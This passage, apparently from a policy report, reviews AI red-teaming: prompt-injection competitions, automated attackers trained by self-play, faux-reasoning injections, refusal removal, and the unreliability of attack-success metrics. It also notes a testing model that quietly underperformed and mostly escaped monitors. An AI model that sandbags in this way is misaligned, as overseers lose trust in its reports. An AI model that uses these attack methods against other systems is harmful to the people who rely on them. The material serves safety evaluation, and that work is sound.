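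These competitions cost more than their low prize totals suggest. The 2025 prizes totalled $171,800 and the successor's $40,000, or about $86 per participant in each. Prizes per successful attack were roughly $3 in 2025 and $5 in the successor. These figures leave out the organisers' staff, the computing, the grading and the many unpaid hours that losing contestants worked.

Contestants look for new routes to harms that the organisers have already chosen, so a competition of this kind is unlikely to reveal a harm that nobody expected. The successor also gave attackers more information than a real criminal would usually have, including the exact action they had to cause. Its results depended heavily on a few people. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes, and four of them each came from a single contestant.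 The most general template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A competition may therefore partly be an expensive way to find a few excellent testers, and nobody seems to have checked whether those people would have found as much if hired for a month.

The choice of target also affects how useful the findings are. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded on one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. Publicly funded researchers who rely on open models may therefore find attacks that reveal little about the best-defended systems.

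Sponsoring these events lets public institutes make comparisons across companies that no single developer can make. Each developer receives the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while UK AISI and the American centre receive the full dataset.

### Automated red-teaming

Most automated methods repeat a simple loop, described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). A program proposes attacks, scores the results and uses the most promising ones to guide the next round. Programs differ in how they generate attacks. Some use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a text would push the model towards the unwanted answer. This requires access to the model's weights and is still unreliable for language models. A well-known version runs 500 rounds of 512 queries, 256,000 in all, to produce one short string of text. Other programs have a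 language model vary the best attempts so far, or train an attacking model by rewarding it whenever it succeeds.

Nasr and colleagues used these methods and human testers against 12 published defences, choosing the attack to suit each defence. Most of the defences had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations, but most now failed more than 90 per cent of the time. One defence let through 2 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, but 96 per cent when a program could adapt the attacks. A list of old attacks is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do, which is a good reason to fund research on search.

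Newer programs can change an attack's whole approach as well as its wording. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent rewrote the program that generates the attacks, while a fixed testing system scored each version. On models the researchers had kept out of development, this method raised the average attack success rate by 17 percentage points over the best earlier method. It needs only ordinary access to the target model.

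OpenAI has gone much further with an attacking model called GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders improve against one another. Each round gives a defender a realistic task, and gives GPT-Red a harmful goal and one place where it may insert text, such as a search result or a file. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender, then submits a final attack. Automatic checks throw out attacks that break the rules. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender takes the harmful action, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. Adding defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied.

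This took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning (training by reward) for OpenAI's recent main models. Running an existing program takes far less. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in plain English, picks from more than 45 known types of attack, runs them and writes a report. The researchers say it cuts weeks of work to hours. Against Meta's Llama Scout it succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, and the operator wrote no code. All three researchers work for Dreadnode, the security company that makes the software, and their evidence is a case study of one open model.

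A program searches only for what its grader rewards. If the grader doesn't count imitating the user's voice as a failure, the search will miss any case in which a chatbot does so. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit in a footnote, where they write that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

### People against programs

Comparisons of human and automated testing reach opposite conclusions, largely because they measure different things.

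*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles on Crucible, a website where people solve puzzles by getting past an AI model's defences. Users solved 69.5 per cent of the puzzles they tried when they used automation, and 47.6 per cent when they worked only by hand.

The gap is probably not all due to automation. Users chose their own method, and those who can write programs may be better at the puzzles anyway. Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones only 8. The researchers had to infer who was using automation, partly from the number of requests, and labelled any session with more than 1,000 as automated and any with 10 or fewer as manual. The study therefore partly compares persistent users with casual ones. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible.

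The paper's speed figures are also inconsistent. It describes successful manual solutions as 5.2 times faster, but its medians, 1.5 and 11.6 minutes, differ by a factor of 7.7. Either way, the comparison means little because, as the researchers point out, someone who can solve a puzzle in two minutes has no reason to write a program for it.

Nasr and colleagues found the opposite. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the people in their competition collectively succeeded every time. But more than 500 people took part, and a scenario counted as a success if any of them succeeded.

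*GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the model GPT-Red, compares the model's attacks on GPT-5.1 with attacks by people. In OpenAI's own copy of the arena that Dziemian and colleagues describe, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and people in 13 per cent.

The human figure of 13 per cent is hard to reconcile with the original competition. Dziemian and colleagues report that even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed at least once in 35 per cent of the scenarios. Contestants must therefore have beaten GPT-5.1 in at least 35 per cent of the scenarios they tried on it. OpenAI may have used a harder selection of scenarios. More likely, the 13 per cent is an average over individual human attacks, since the technical paper gives average success rates for the same comparison. If so, OpenAI compared the typical human attack with the final product of a program that had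 practised on its target. GPT-Red is probably better than most people at this task, but its lead over a whole crowd could be much smaller than 84 per cent against 13.

It is also unclear whether programs discover new kinds of attack. OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack, in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning. Contestants had already used attacks of this general kind in Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition, where the organisers listed "faux reasoning" among the common strategies. GPT-Red may have found a more elaborate version, and finding one without being shown it is impressive, but this is weak evidence that programs will find attacks that people have missed.

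A fairer comparison would assign testers to methods at random, give each method the same scenarios and dollar budget, and count the different kinds of failure each finds. It would also report the best human result as well as the average. Companies that sell automated testing are poorly placed to do this convincingly, so the study would suit a public funder.

### Mixed teams

In a mixed team, people usually supply the ideas and programs test variations on them. When OpenAI tested its image generator DALL-E 3, experts first found gaps, such as ways to obtain sexual or misleading images. GPT-4 then generated many more requests like theirs, and another program checked how the system handled them. Ahmad and colleagues expect automation to free people for the most valuable work and reduce how much unpleasant material they have to read.

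Variations stay close to the examples they started from, so if the experts overlook a type of failure, a thousand variations on their prompts will probably miss it too. There is also little evidence on when to stop exploring and hand over to the program.

Mulla and colleagues found that users who relied entirely on automation solved 76.9 per cent of their puzzles, while those who combined it with manual work solved 63.1 per cent. The mixed group probably faced harder puzzles, since a user who failed by hand and then wrote a program would count as mixed, so the gap doesn't show that human involvement lowered the success rate. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red responds well to a few examples or some general guidance, which suggests that it would work well with an expert. But OpenAI's published comparison is between GPT-Red and people working without it.

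### How instructions change the results

Every tester needs instructions on what to look for. In November 2026, Feffer and colleagues followed their review of past red-teaming exercises with an experiment on how much the wording of those instructions matters.

The researchers took real instructions from five organisations, including Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI. A language model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (physical, psychological and loss of personal autonomy) and at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model then acted as the tester, writing 100 attacks for each version and refining them using a standard method. The researchers ran every attack against five open models, which produced 22,500 responses, and kept 20,812 after removing faulty ones. Another AI model graded these from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

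| What varied in the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| How precisely they named the harm | Broad area 18.3%; narrower area 16.1%; one specific harm 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%; medium 14.9%; long 19.2% |
| Examples of bad behaviour | With 21.7%; without 14.4% |
| A definition of harm | With 15.1%; without 18.7% |

The averages combine results that differed by type of harm. Asking for one specific psychological harm worked better than naming the broad area, but asking for a specific physical harm worked worse. On GLM-5.2, one of the better-guarded models, the specific physical request cut the success rate from 13.9 to 5.3 per cent, apparently because the model detected the danger and refused. The researchers repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model as the tester and again as the target, and found the same main patterns.

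They conclude that instructions strongly shape results. In their statistical model, a typical change in the area of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target model shifts them by 1.31. The area of harm the instructions cover therefore matters nearly as much as the target model. But neither predicts well whether a particular attack will work. The measured properties of the instructions explain about 6 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and adding the differences between targets, areas of harm and sets of instructions raises this to about 10 per cent.

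The findings on examples and definitions are the least secure. The researchers compared organisations whose original instructions did or didn't include them, rather than adding or removing them experimentally. With only five sets of instructions, some other difference between the organisations could explain the results. A high success rate also doesn't guarantee broad coverage, because examples might lead a tester to repeat one attack that works.

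The biggest gap is that all of the testers were AI models. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations cannot replace research with people, and a human study need not be large. If examples made as much difference to people as they did to the models, a study would need about 430 independent attempts with examples and 430 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more in practice because one person's attempts resemble each other, but still far fewer than a Gray Swan competition collects. A public competition could run the study almost for free by giving its contestants different instructions at random.

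### How many kinds of failure remain?

When a red team reports 58 kinds of failure, nobody knows whether it missed another 5 or another 500. This coverage problem affects every method.

To estimate how many defects an inspection has missed, software engineers use a method borrowed from biologists, who use it to count animals. The biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In software, two teams look for defects separately and then compare their lists.

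Suppose team A finds 40 kinds of failure in an AI system, team B finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 40, or 30 per cent. If it also found 30 per cent of all the kinds that exist, then its own 30 are 30 per cent of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 kinds, which would leave 42 undiscovered. The estimate is rough even in ideal conditions. A standard correction for small numbers gives a total of about 97, with a standard error of 16, so a total anywhere from about 65 to 130 is plausible.

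The method assumes that teams search independently, but real testers read the same research and use the same tools. If this raised the overlap from 12 to 20, the estimate would fall to 60 and the teams would appear to be almost finished. Hiring teams with different specialities lowers the overlap, and an overlap of 4 would raise the estimate to 300.

The method also assumes that a team is as likely to find one failure as any other. Suppose a system has 50 kinds of failure that are easy to find and 200 that are hard. Team A finds 60 per cent of the easy kinds and 5 per cent of the hard ones, for a total of 40. Team B finds 50 per cent of the easy kinds and 2.5 per cent of the hard ones, for a total of 30. The teams can expect to have about 15 in common, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is then 40 × 30 / 15 = 80, when the true total is 250. This error is especially worrying because the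 hard failures may be the ones that only a skilled attacker would find.

Counting is also difficult, because the teams have to agree on what makes two failures the same kind. Dziemian and colleagues used an AI model to write more than 150,000 descriptions of the strategies in their competition. Software grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, and the researchers settled on a final list of 27. An estimate based on the clusters would be very different from one based on the final list. Developers also update their models, so the set of failures may change between the two searches.

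The same competition offers weak evidence about coverage. Successful attacks on every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that contestants were running out of them. But the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so a contestant could add to the count by making small changes to one attack. A graph of new kinds of attack against attempts would be more informative. If it flattened out, more of the same searching would be unlikely to find much. The British and American institutes have the data to draw this graph.

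Researchers could also check the estimates by planting a known number of flaws in a model, having several teams look for them, and comparing the estimated total with the true one. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so success would not prove that the method works on a real product, though failure would be a good reason to stop using it. The experiment needs no access to a company's latest model, and its results would help anyone who interprets red-team reports.

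### Can AI take over the search?

At OpenAI, AI already does much of the searching for prompt injection attacks. After the company used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts in the copied arena. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack in a dataset from the original competition, except one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. These are impressive results for a problem that looked intractable in 2025, but they don't show how GPT-5.6 would fare against people who can invent new attacks on it. Later rounds of the public competition are a better test of that.

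Prompt injection testing suits automation because success is easy to define, such as the agent sending a particular file. Automating the rest of red-teaming would require AI that can decide what is worth looking for and that makes an honest effort to find it.

A refusal does little damage to a red-teaming exercise because the team can see it. When the testing model in the experiment by Feffer and colleagues refused to write attacks with its reasoning switched on, they switched the reasoning off. Undetected underperformance is much worse, because a short list of findings looks the same whether the system is sound or the testing model underperformed. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour. Reading the model's reasoning may not solve the problem either. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, as "deeply worried" that such reasoning is becoming less useful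 for monitoring.

A model like GPT-Red, which earned rewards for successful attacks throughout its training, may be less likely to hold back than a general model asked to help with safety. Even so, anyone who relies on an AI tester should check whether it is holding back. They could plant flaws and count how many it finds, or describe the same job in several ways and compare the results. Research on such checks looks like a better use of public money than building a rival to GPT-Red, which would cost a great deal and be dangerous to publish.

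### What private testing leaves out

Developers pay for tests of agents, and several sponsor the Gray Swan competitions, but these tests usually involve one agent, one piece of hostile text and a harmful goal chosen in advance. Even GPT-Red could change only a single tool response or a small set of files. In practice, a travel company's agent may pass a booking to an airline's agent, which consults a third company's payment system. Majumdar and colleagues argue that many failures come from interactions like these, and that red-teaming focuses too much on single models. Since no company controls the whole chain, none has a strong reason to test it. Agents can also cause damage when nobody is attacking them, as the break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026 showed.

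Long interactions get less attention because they are hard to search. If a tester considers three possible replies at each of ten turns, there are 3^10, or 59,049, different conversations. Dziemian and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the attacker and the agent one turn each, so their results don't show how well the models resist an attacker who adapts over several turns. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that static, single-turn tests can miss failures that appear only in use or over a longer period. For example, somebody who talks to a chatbot every day for months may come to depend on it too much, even though no single answer would look wrong. Schwartz and colleagues suggest using red-teaming to identify possible failures and field tests with ordinary users to find out how common they are. Research grants are well suited to such work because they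 often fund studies that last months, which is too long for a company about to release a model.

Less-used languages are a simpler case of neglect. Dheekonda and colleagues note that safety training is particularly weak in languages with little written material for models to learn from, and Majumdar and colleagues cite research that found most testing is in English. A developer earns little from a language with a few hundred thousand speakers, yet the tests need people who can write attacks in it and judge the answers. Machine translation can help with writing the attacks, but it may lose the slang or local references that make an answer harmful. Singapore's 2024 exercise on cultural bias showed that governments can share this work across borders. A funder could begin by repeating one English exercise in ten other languages with the same scenarios and budget, which would at least show how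 much the results differ from those in English.

The largest gap may be in methods for testing specialised scientific models, such as those that design proteins or predict how chemicals behave. The competitions and automated attackers described above all target models that communicate mainly in language. Most of their methods do not transfer to a model that outputs molecular structures, because there may be no refusal to overcome and no text for a grader to read. Judging whether a design is dangerous could require a specialist, a simulation or a laboratory experiment that would itself be hazardous. Some of these models come from university groups that are unlikely to have a red team. Government specialists in biological and chemical weapons could help define what counts as a failure before testing starts.

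## How can a red-team finding be checked?

Suppose a tester at the furniture retailer reports that the shopping assistant refunded a two-year-old sofa because the customer's email contained a hidden instruction to approve the claim. Before the retailer pays to fix the assistant, somebody has to validate the finding, which means checking that it is real, repeatable and as serious as the tester says.

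### From report to repair

An engineer starts by repeating the attack. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same attack may work on one try and fail on the next. If it works one time in five, an engineer has an 80 per cent chance of missing it with one try and an 11 per cent chance with ten. A useful report therefore gives a count, such as 4 successes in 20 tries, along with the model version and its settings.

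Outsiders who test a commercial model may find that the version they attacked no longer exists. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated graders, left out commercial models partly because companies update or withdraw them without notice. The researchers also found that submitting harmful material often led to account suspensions. A developer could solve both problems by keeping old versions available to approved testers.

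The refund log shows whether the sofa attack succeeded. The team then checks whether it already knows about the failure. Suppose another tester obtained a refund by hiding the instruction in a PDF. The two findings might come from one flaw or two, which affects bug-bounty payments and estimates of how many flaws remain. One practical rule is to treat findings as duplicates if the same repair stops both. But the team can only apply this rule after the repair, and a crude repair, such as switching off refunds, would make every refund finding a duplicate.

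Severity depends on how much damage the failure could do and how easily someone could cause it. An attack that works one time in five can still be severe, because an attacker can keep trying, for example by sending more emails. Raters can also react more to wording than to danger. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports swings of 100 points in people's harm ratings when the same dangerous request was phrased differently.

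Amazon used a stricter procedure when it tested whether one of its models could help non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Two technical experts and two experts on attackers' operations scored each plan independently, without knowing whether the model had helped to write it (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). If two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 points on a percentage scale, another expert joined in. The researchers then averaged the scores. This limits the influence of any one rater, but an average can hide disagreement about what counts as serious.

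The retailer also needs to know the cause, because different faults need different repairs. The model may fail to distinguish a customer's text from its own instructions, or the surrounding software may have passed the email along as if the retailer had written it. Engineers can look for the cause by changing one element at a time and rerunning the attack, but results vary randomly between runs, which makes this slow. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 20 per cent success rate from a 5 per cent one, they would need about 75 tries of each version. Finding the cause is harder still when a system fails only after a long series of interactions. DARPA listed such failures among the first research challenges for AI Forge and asked for methods that work without access to the model's internals.

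After the repair, the team tries the attack again. If the attack used to work one time in five, 14 failures in a row would be convincing, because that would happen less than 5 per cent of the time if the repair had done nothing. An attack that used to work one time in 100 would need 299 failures in a row. Those counts cover only the attack's original wording, so the team needs to test variations separately. Majumdar and colleagues add that someone should check that the repair has not caused new problems.

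Amazon trained its model on examples aimed at the weaknesses it had found and updated its content filter. When it repeated the assessment, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The two results are comparable because the assessment was the same, but a model trained against a particular test may still fail a close variation of it.

### How often graders are wrong

Most findings are hard to grade because the unwanted result is a piece of text, and somebody has to decide whether it is harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or left the decision to the grading software.

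The researchers then compared eight automated graders on the same 1,040 responses. The responses came from two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, under an attack that adds a computer-generated string to a harmful request. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand and counted 48 successes, a rate of 4.6 per cent. For four of the graders, the paper gives both kinds of error:

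| Grader | Successes missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 failures | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI's moderation tool came closest to the human's overall rate, but only because its 45 false alarms, out of 58 flagged responses, nearly offset its 35 misses. It processes an answer without the question, so it often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. It also has no category for misinformation, which accounted for 23 of the misses.

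Simple percentages of agreement hide such failures. A grader that called every attempt a failure would agree with the human 95 per cent of the time, and the moderation tool managed 92. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The eight graders ranged from 0.21 for the moderation tool to 0.81 for GPT-4o with written criteria. Kappa can be unstable or misleadingly low when nearly every case has the same label, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports plain agreement alongside the chance-corrected measures.

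*A Coin Flip for Safety* found graders much less reliable. Its researchers attacked four open models, used one grader to judge the outputs, and had people label 6,642 of those it flagged as harmful. The people judged only 1,437 (22 per cent) to be harmful. (The paper prints 78 per cent beside that count, apparently having swapped the harmful and harmless shares.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other graders did little better than chance. Combining graders did not solve the problem, because on some types of request they were almost unanimous but wrong.

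The coin-toss result applies to difficult cases, because one grader had already flagged every output, which removed the easy refusals. Wan and colleagues kept the easy cases, and all eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. But the 112 disputed responses included 39 of the 48 real successes. Together, the two studies suggest that automated graders are reliable on plain refusals but less reliable on the few cases that determine the attack success rate.

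Most of these graders are small or old, and a leading model from late 2026 might do better. But newer graders still have this problem. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recently released graders produced attack success rates about 30 per cent apart on the same two models.

People also disagree with each other. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two specialists independently labelled 198 actions by AI agents that operate phones, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for their kappa ran from 0.69 to 0.85. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) measured agreement between human ratings of harm with a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.80 overall but ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o's outputs to 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. An automated grader with a kappa of 0.81 may therefore agree with a person about as well as another person would. Some of the disagreement comes from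 gaps in knowledge. Wan and colleagues found that someone who can program can judge whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

### Correcting for grader error

If a grader's error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their average effect. Let *s* be the share of true successes that the grader catches and *c* the share of true failures that it clears. If the true success rate is *t*, the grader will report

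observed rate = *s* × *t* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *t*).

The first part is the successes it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (observed rate + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Epidemiologists use the formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

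Suppose a grader catches 90 per cent of real successes, correctly rejects 95 per cent of real failures, and reports a success rate of 8 per cent. The true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 3.5 per cent. In 1,000 attempts there would be about 35 real successes, of which the grader would catch 32. It would also wrongly flag 48 of the 965 failures as successes. Three in five of its reported successes would therefore be false, even though it is fairly accurate on both successes and failures, because failures are so much more common.

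The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of *s* and *c*, which come from a human-labelled sample. If the 95 per cent figure came from checking 200 true failures, its margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way, and the corrected success rate could be anything from zero to nearly 7 per cent. With 2,000 checked failures, the range for the corrected rate would narrow to roughly 2.4 to 4.7 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way of dividing the labelling effort to narrow that interval.

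Measuring a grader's errors once and applying the same correction to every model can make comparisons between models badly misleading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a test with exam questions in which one such comparison identified the wrong model as the more accurate, with high confidence.

The same thing happens with the data from Wan and colleagues. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 real successes against Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama 3, largely because it missed fake news and fake reviews. It put the success rates at 4.4 per cent for Llama 2 and 1.9 per cent for Llama 3, while the human labels gave 4.2 and 5.0 per cent. Correcting both classifier figures with its average error rates gives 6.9 and 2.4 per cent. Llama 3 was slightly more vulnerable than Llama 2 according to the human labels, but the correction makes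 it look even safer relative to Llama 2 than the raw figures did.

Fiedler recommends checking *s* + *c* − 1, the bottom of the fraction, separately for each model. If it is 0.2, the formula multiplies any error in the top of the fraction by five. If the value differs clearly between models, a shared correction is unsafe, so each new model may need its own set of human labels.

### Why attack success rates often cannot be compared

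A model with an attack success rate of 10 per cent may be no safer than one with a rate of 60 per cent if the two figures come from studies that allowed different numbers of attempts. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of working on each try has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries, so a study could accurately report either 1 or 63 per cent for the same system.

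*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, sets two conditions for fairly comparing attack success rates: the rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must do so accurately. The researchers found that published studies often break the first condition. One study reported a success rate of 89 per cent for a new attack and 31 per cent for an older one, but the new attack could use the best of 392 responses to each request, while the older one got a single response. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98 per cent of the time.

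They also tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to one of the Llama 2 models without any disguise, 50 times each, with the model's randomness turned up. It answered 83 per cent of them at least once. The best of 17 purpose-built attacks in an earlier study had reached 88 per cent on that model with a similar number of tries. The two studies used slightly different graders, so the five-point gap means little. A new attack should at least succeed more often than repeating the same undisguised request.

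The 63 per cent figure also assumes that every request has the same chance of working. If one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, the average success rate for a single try is again 1 per cent, but it is still 1 per cent after every request has been tried 100 times. Researchers therefore cannot calculate the rate for 100 tries from the rate for one. They have to measure both, or publish a curve showing how success grows with the number of tries.

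False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, a perfectly safe system has a 63 per cent chance of appearing to fail at least once in 100 tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked at a method that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request. In one comparison, the method appeared to be the most successful attack, but it came last once the researchers allowed for false alarms.

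Definitions of harm differ as well. Some of the 160 requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps, or asked how adult websites charge their customers. The study that supplied the requests reported that attacks worked especially well on political ones, which OpenAI's policy prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against that policy and found that answering one would clearly break it, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. An attack that got a model to answer all ten would still have a success rate of 100 per cent, although only one answer would clearly break the policy.

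The choice of grader can reverse a ranking. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer than Llama 2, whereas OpenAI's moderation tool made it look more dangerous. The human labels showed little difference between the two models. A fair comparison needs the same requests, definition of harm and number of attempts for each system, as well as a grader whose errors have been measured on each. Wan and colleagues also suggest reporting results from more than one grader, which would have exposed this reversal.

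### Testing with and without safeguards

CSET proposed comparing a model with its safeguards to the same model without them, which can distinguish between two systems that look equally safe. Suppose two models each give harmful help on 6 of 100 requests. Without safeguards, the first helps with 60 and the second with 6. The first model's safeguards stopped 90 per cent of its harmful responses, while the second model's stopped none. The second model gave little harmful help because it was less capable. If a later version is more capable, its safeguards may not hold.

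CSET offered no trial data, but the experiment by Wan and colleagues comes close to a trial. The researchers attacked the two Meta models in the ordinary way and also edited the models' internal workings to remove their tendency to refuse. For both models, all eight graders reported higher success rates after the edit, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The ordinary attack therefore failed mostly because the models refused, not because they lacked the knowledge. The size of the increase depended heavily on the grader.

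The proposal has practical limits. With a closed model, only the developer can supply an unguarded version, and sharing that version is dangerous. Removing the safeguards may also change the model's abilities, not just how often it refuses. Testers still have to distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* gave incomplete or malformed actions a separate label, so that an agent that pressed the wrong button did not count as safe. Even so, the paired test provides information that a single success rate cannot, and public funders could reasonably require it in studies of safeguards that use open models.

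CSET also proposes measuring how much a prompt must change before it gets past a safeguard. Edit distance counts the characters or words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. If an attack needed 5 changes on last year's model and 200 on this year's, the safeguards might have improved.

Edit distance has little to do with meaning or effort. Adding "not" to a request changes only a few characters but can reverse its meaning, while translating it into Polish changes nearly every character and keeps the meaning. A program can also add 200 random characters as easily as 5. Edit distance doesn't count repeated attempts, and 83 per cent of the repeated requests to Llama 2 eventually worked with an edit distance of zero. Testers can also never be sure that they have found the smallest change that works. The measure could help sort similar attacks on successive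 versions of one model, but the number of attempts, the time and the money an attacker needs would be more informative.

### Is a dangerous answer correct and useful?

A chatbot that gives confident instructions for making a chemical weapon has failed to refuse, but it may not have helped anyone, because the instructions could be wrong or a search engine could supply the same information. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier research in which many supposed successes turned out to be invented or useless. Its labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions would not work, and Wan and colleagues did the same for requests about weapons. A success rate measured this way shows how often a model tries to comply, but not how useful its answers are.

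Specialists can check whether a model's answer is correct, but finding out whether it is useful requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. In the Amazon study, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for invented scenarios. Some had only ordinary internet search, some had the model from the start, and others planned without it and then revised with its help. The researchers counted the model's help as material only if planning with the model from the start and revising with it both showed a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale on the same measure.

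The 67 experts found expert-level instruction in model-assisted plans in all four fields, ranging from 19 per cent of plans in biology to 69 per cent in chemistry. Only the radiological plans met the test for material help. A red team that read the chemistry answers would have had good reason to be alarmed, yet the plans were not sufficiently better to pass the test. However, the test is strict, and with about 45 people in most groups, the study could easily have missed a smaller effect. Gupta and colleagues note that experts had to estimate whether the plans would work, since nobody could ethically carry them out.

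A laboratory trial with safer tasks comes closer to real conditions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on them. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group finished the core tasks.

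This does not show that the models were useless. The trial was designed for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent, and so few people finished that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with a modest benefit or none, and makes a very large benefit unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

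Tests on a computer had much more alarming results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17. Part of the difference may be because laboratory work requires skills that are hard to learn from text. But Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the laboratory trial's transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They also found that the advice had become more accurate by 2026, so the trial's reassuring result may no longer hold.

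The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors. That is about $12,400 per participant, and more than the $1.5 million limit for a first-round AI Forge project. It is within the range of two well-known biology benchmarks, which METR puts at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. A conclusive trial would be larger. If 6.6 per cent of people finish without AI, it would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. METR says that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. This favours having a permanent centre repeat the trial rather than setting up a new team for every study.

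No red team could run such a trial for every alarming answer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends using a few rigorous trials to develop cheaper benchmarks that could be run on many models. Until those benchmarks exist, red teams should record separately that the safeguard failed, whether specialists consider the answer correct, and whether anyone has shown that it helps. The developer can repair the safeguard without waiting for evidence that the answer helps.

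### What validation research would have to deliver

In its AI Forge challenge on turning red-team findings into repeatable tests, DARPA described much of what is missing. It also asked for shared categories of attack, uniform measures of performance against attackers who adapt, and results reliable enough for officials to use when deciding whether to certify a system.

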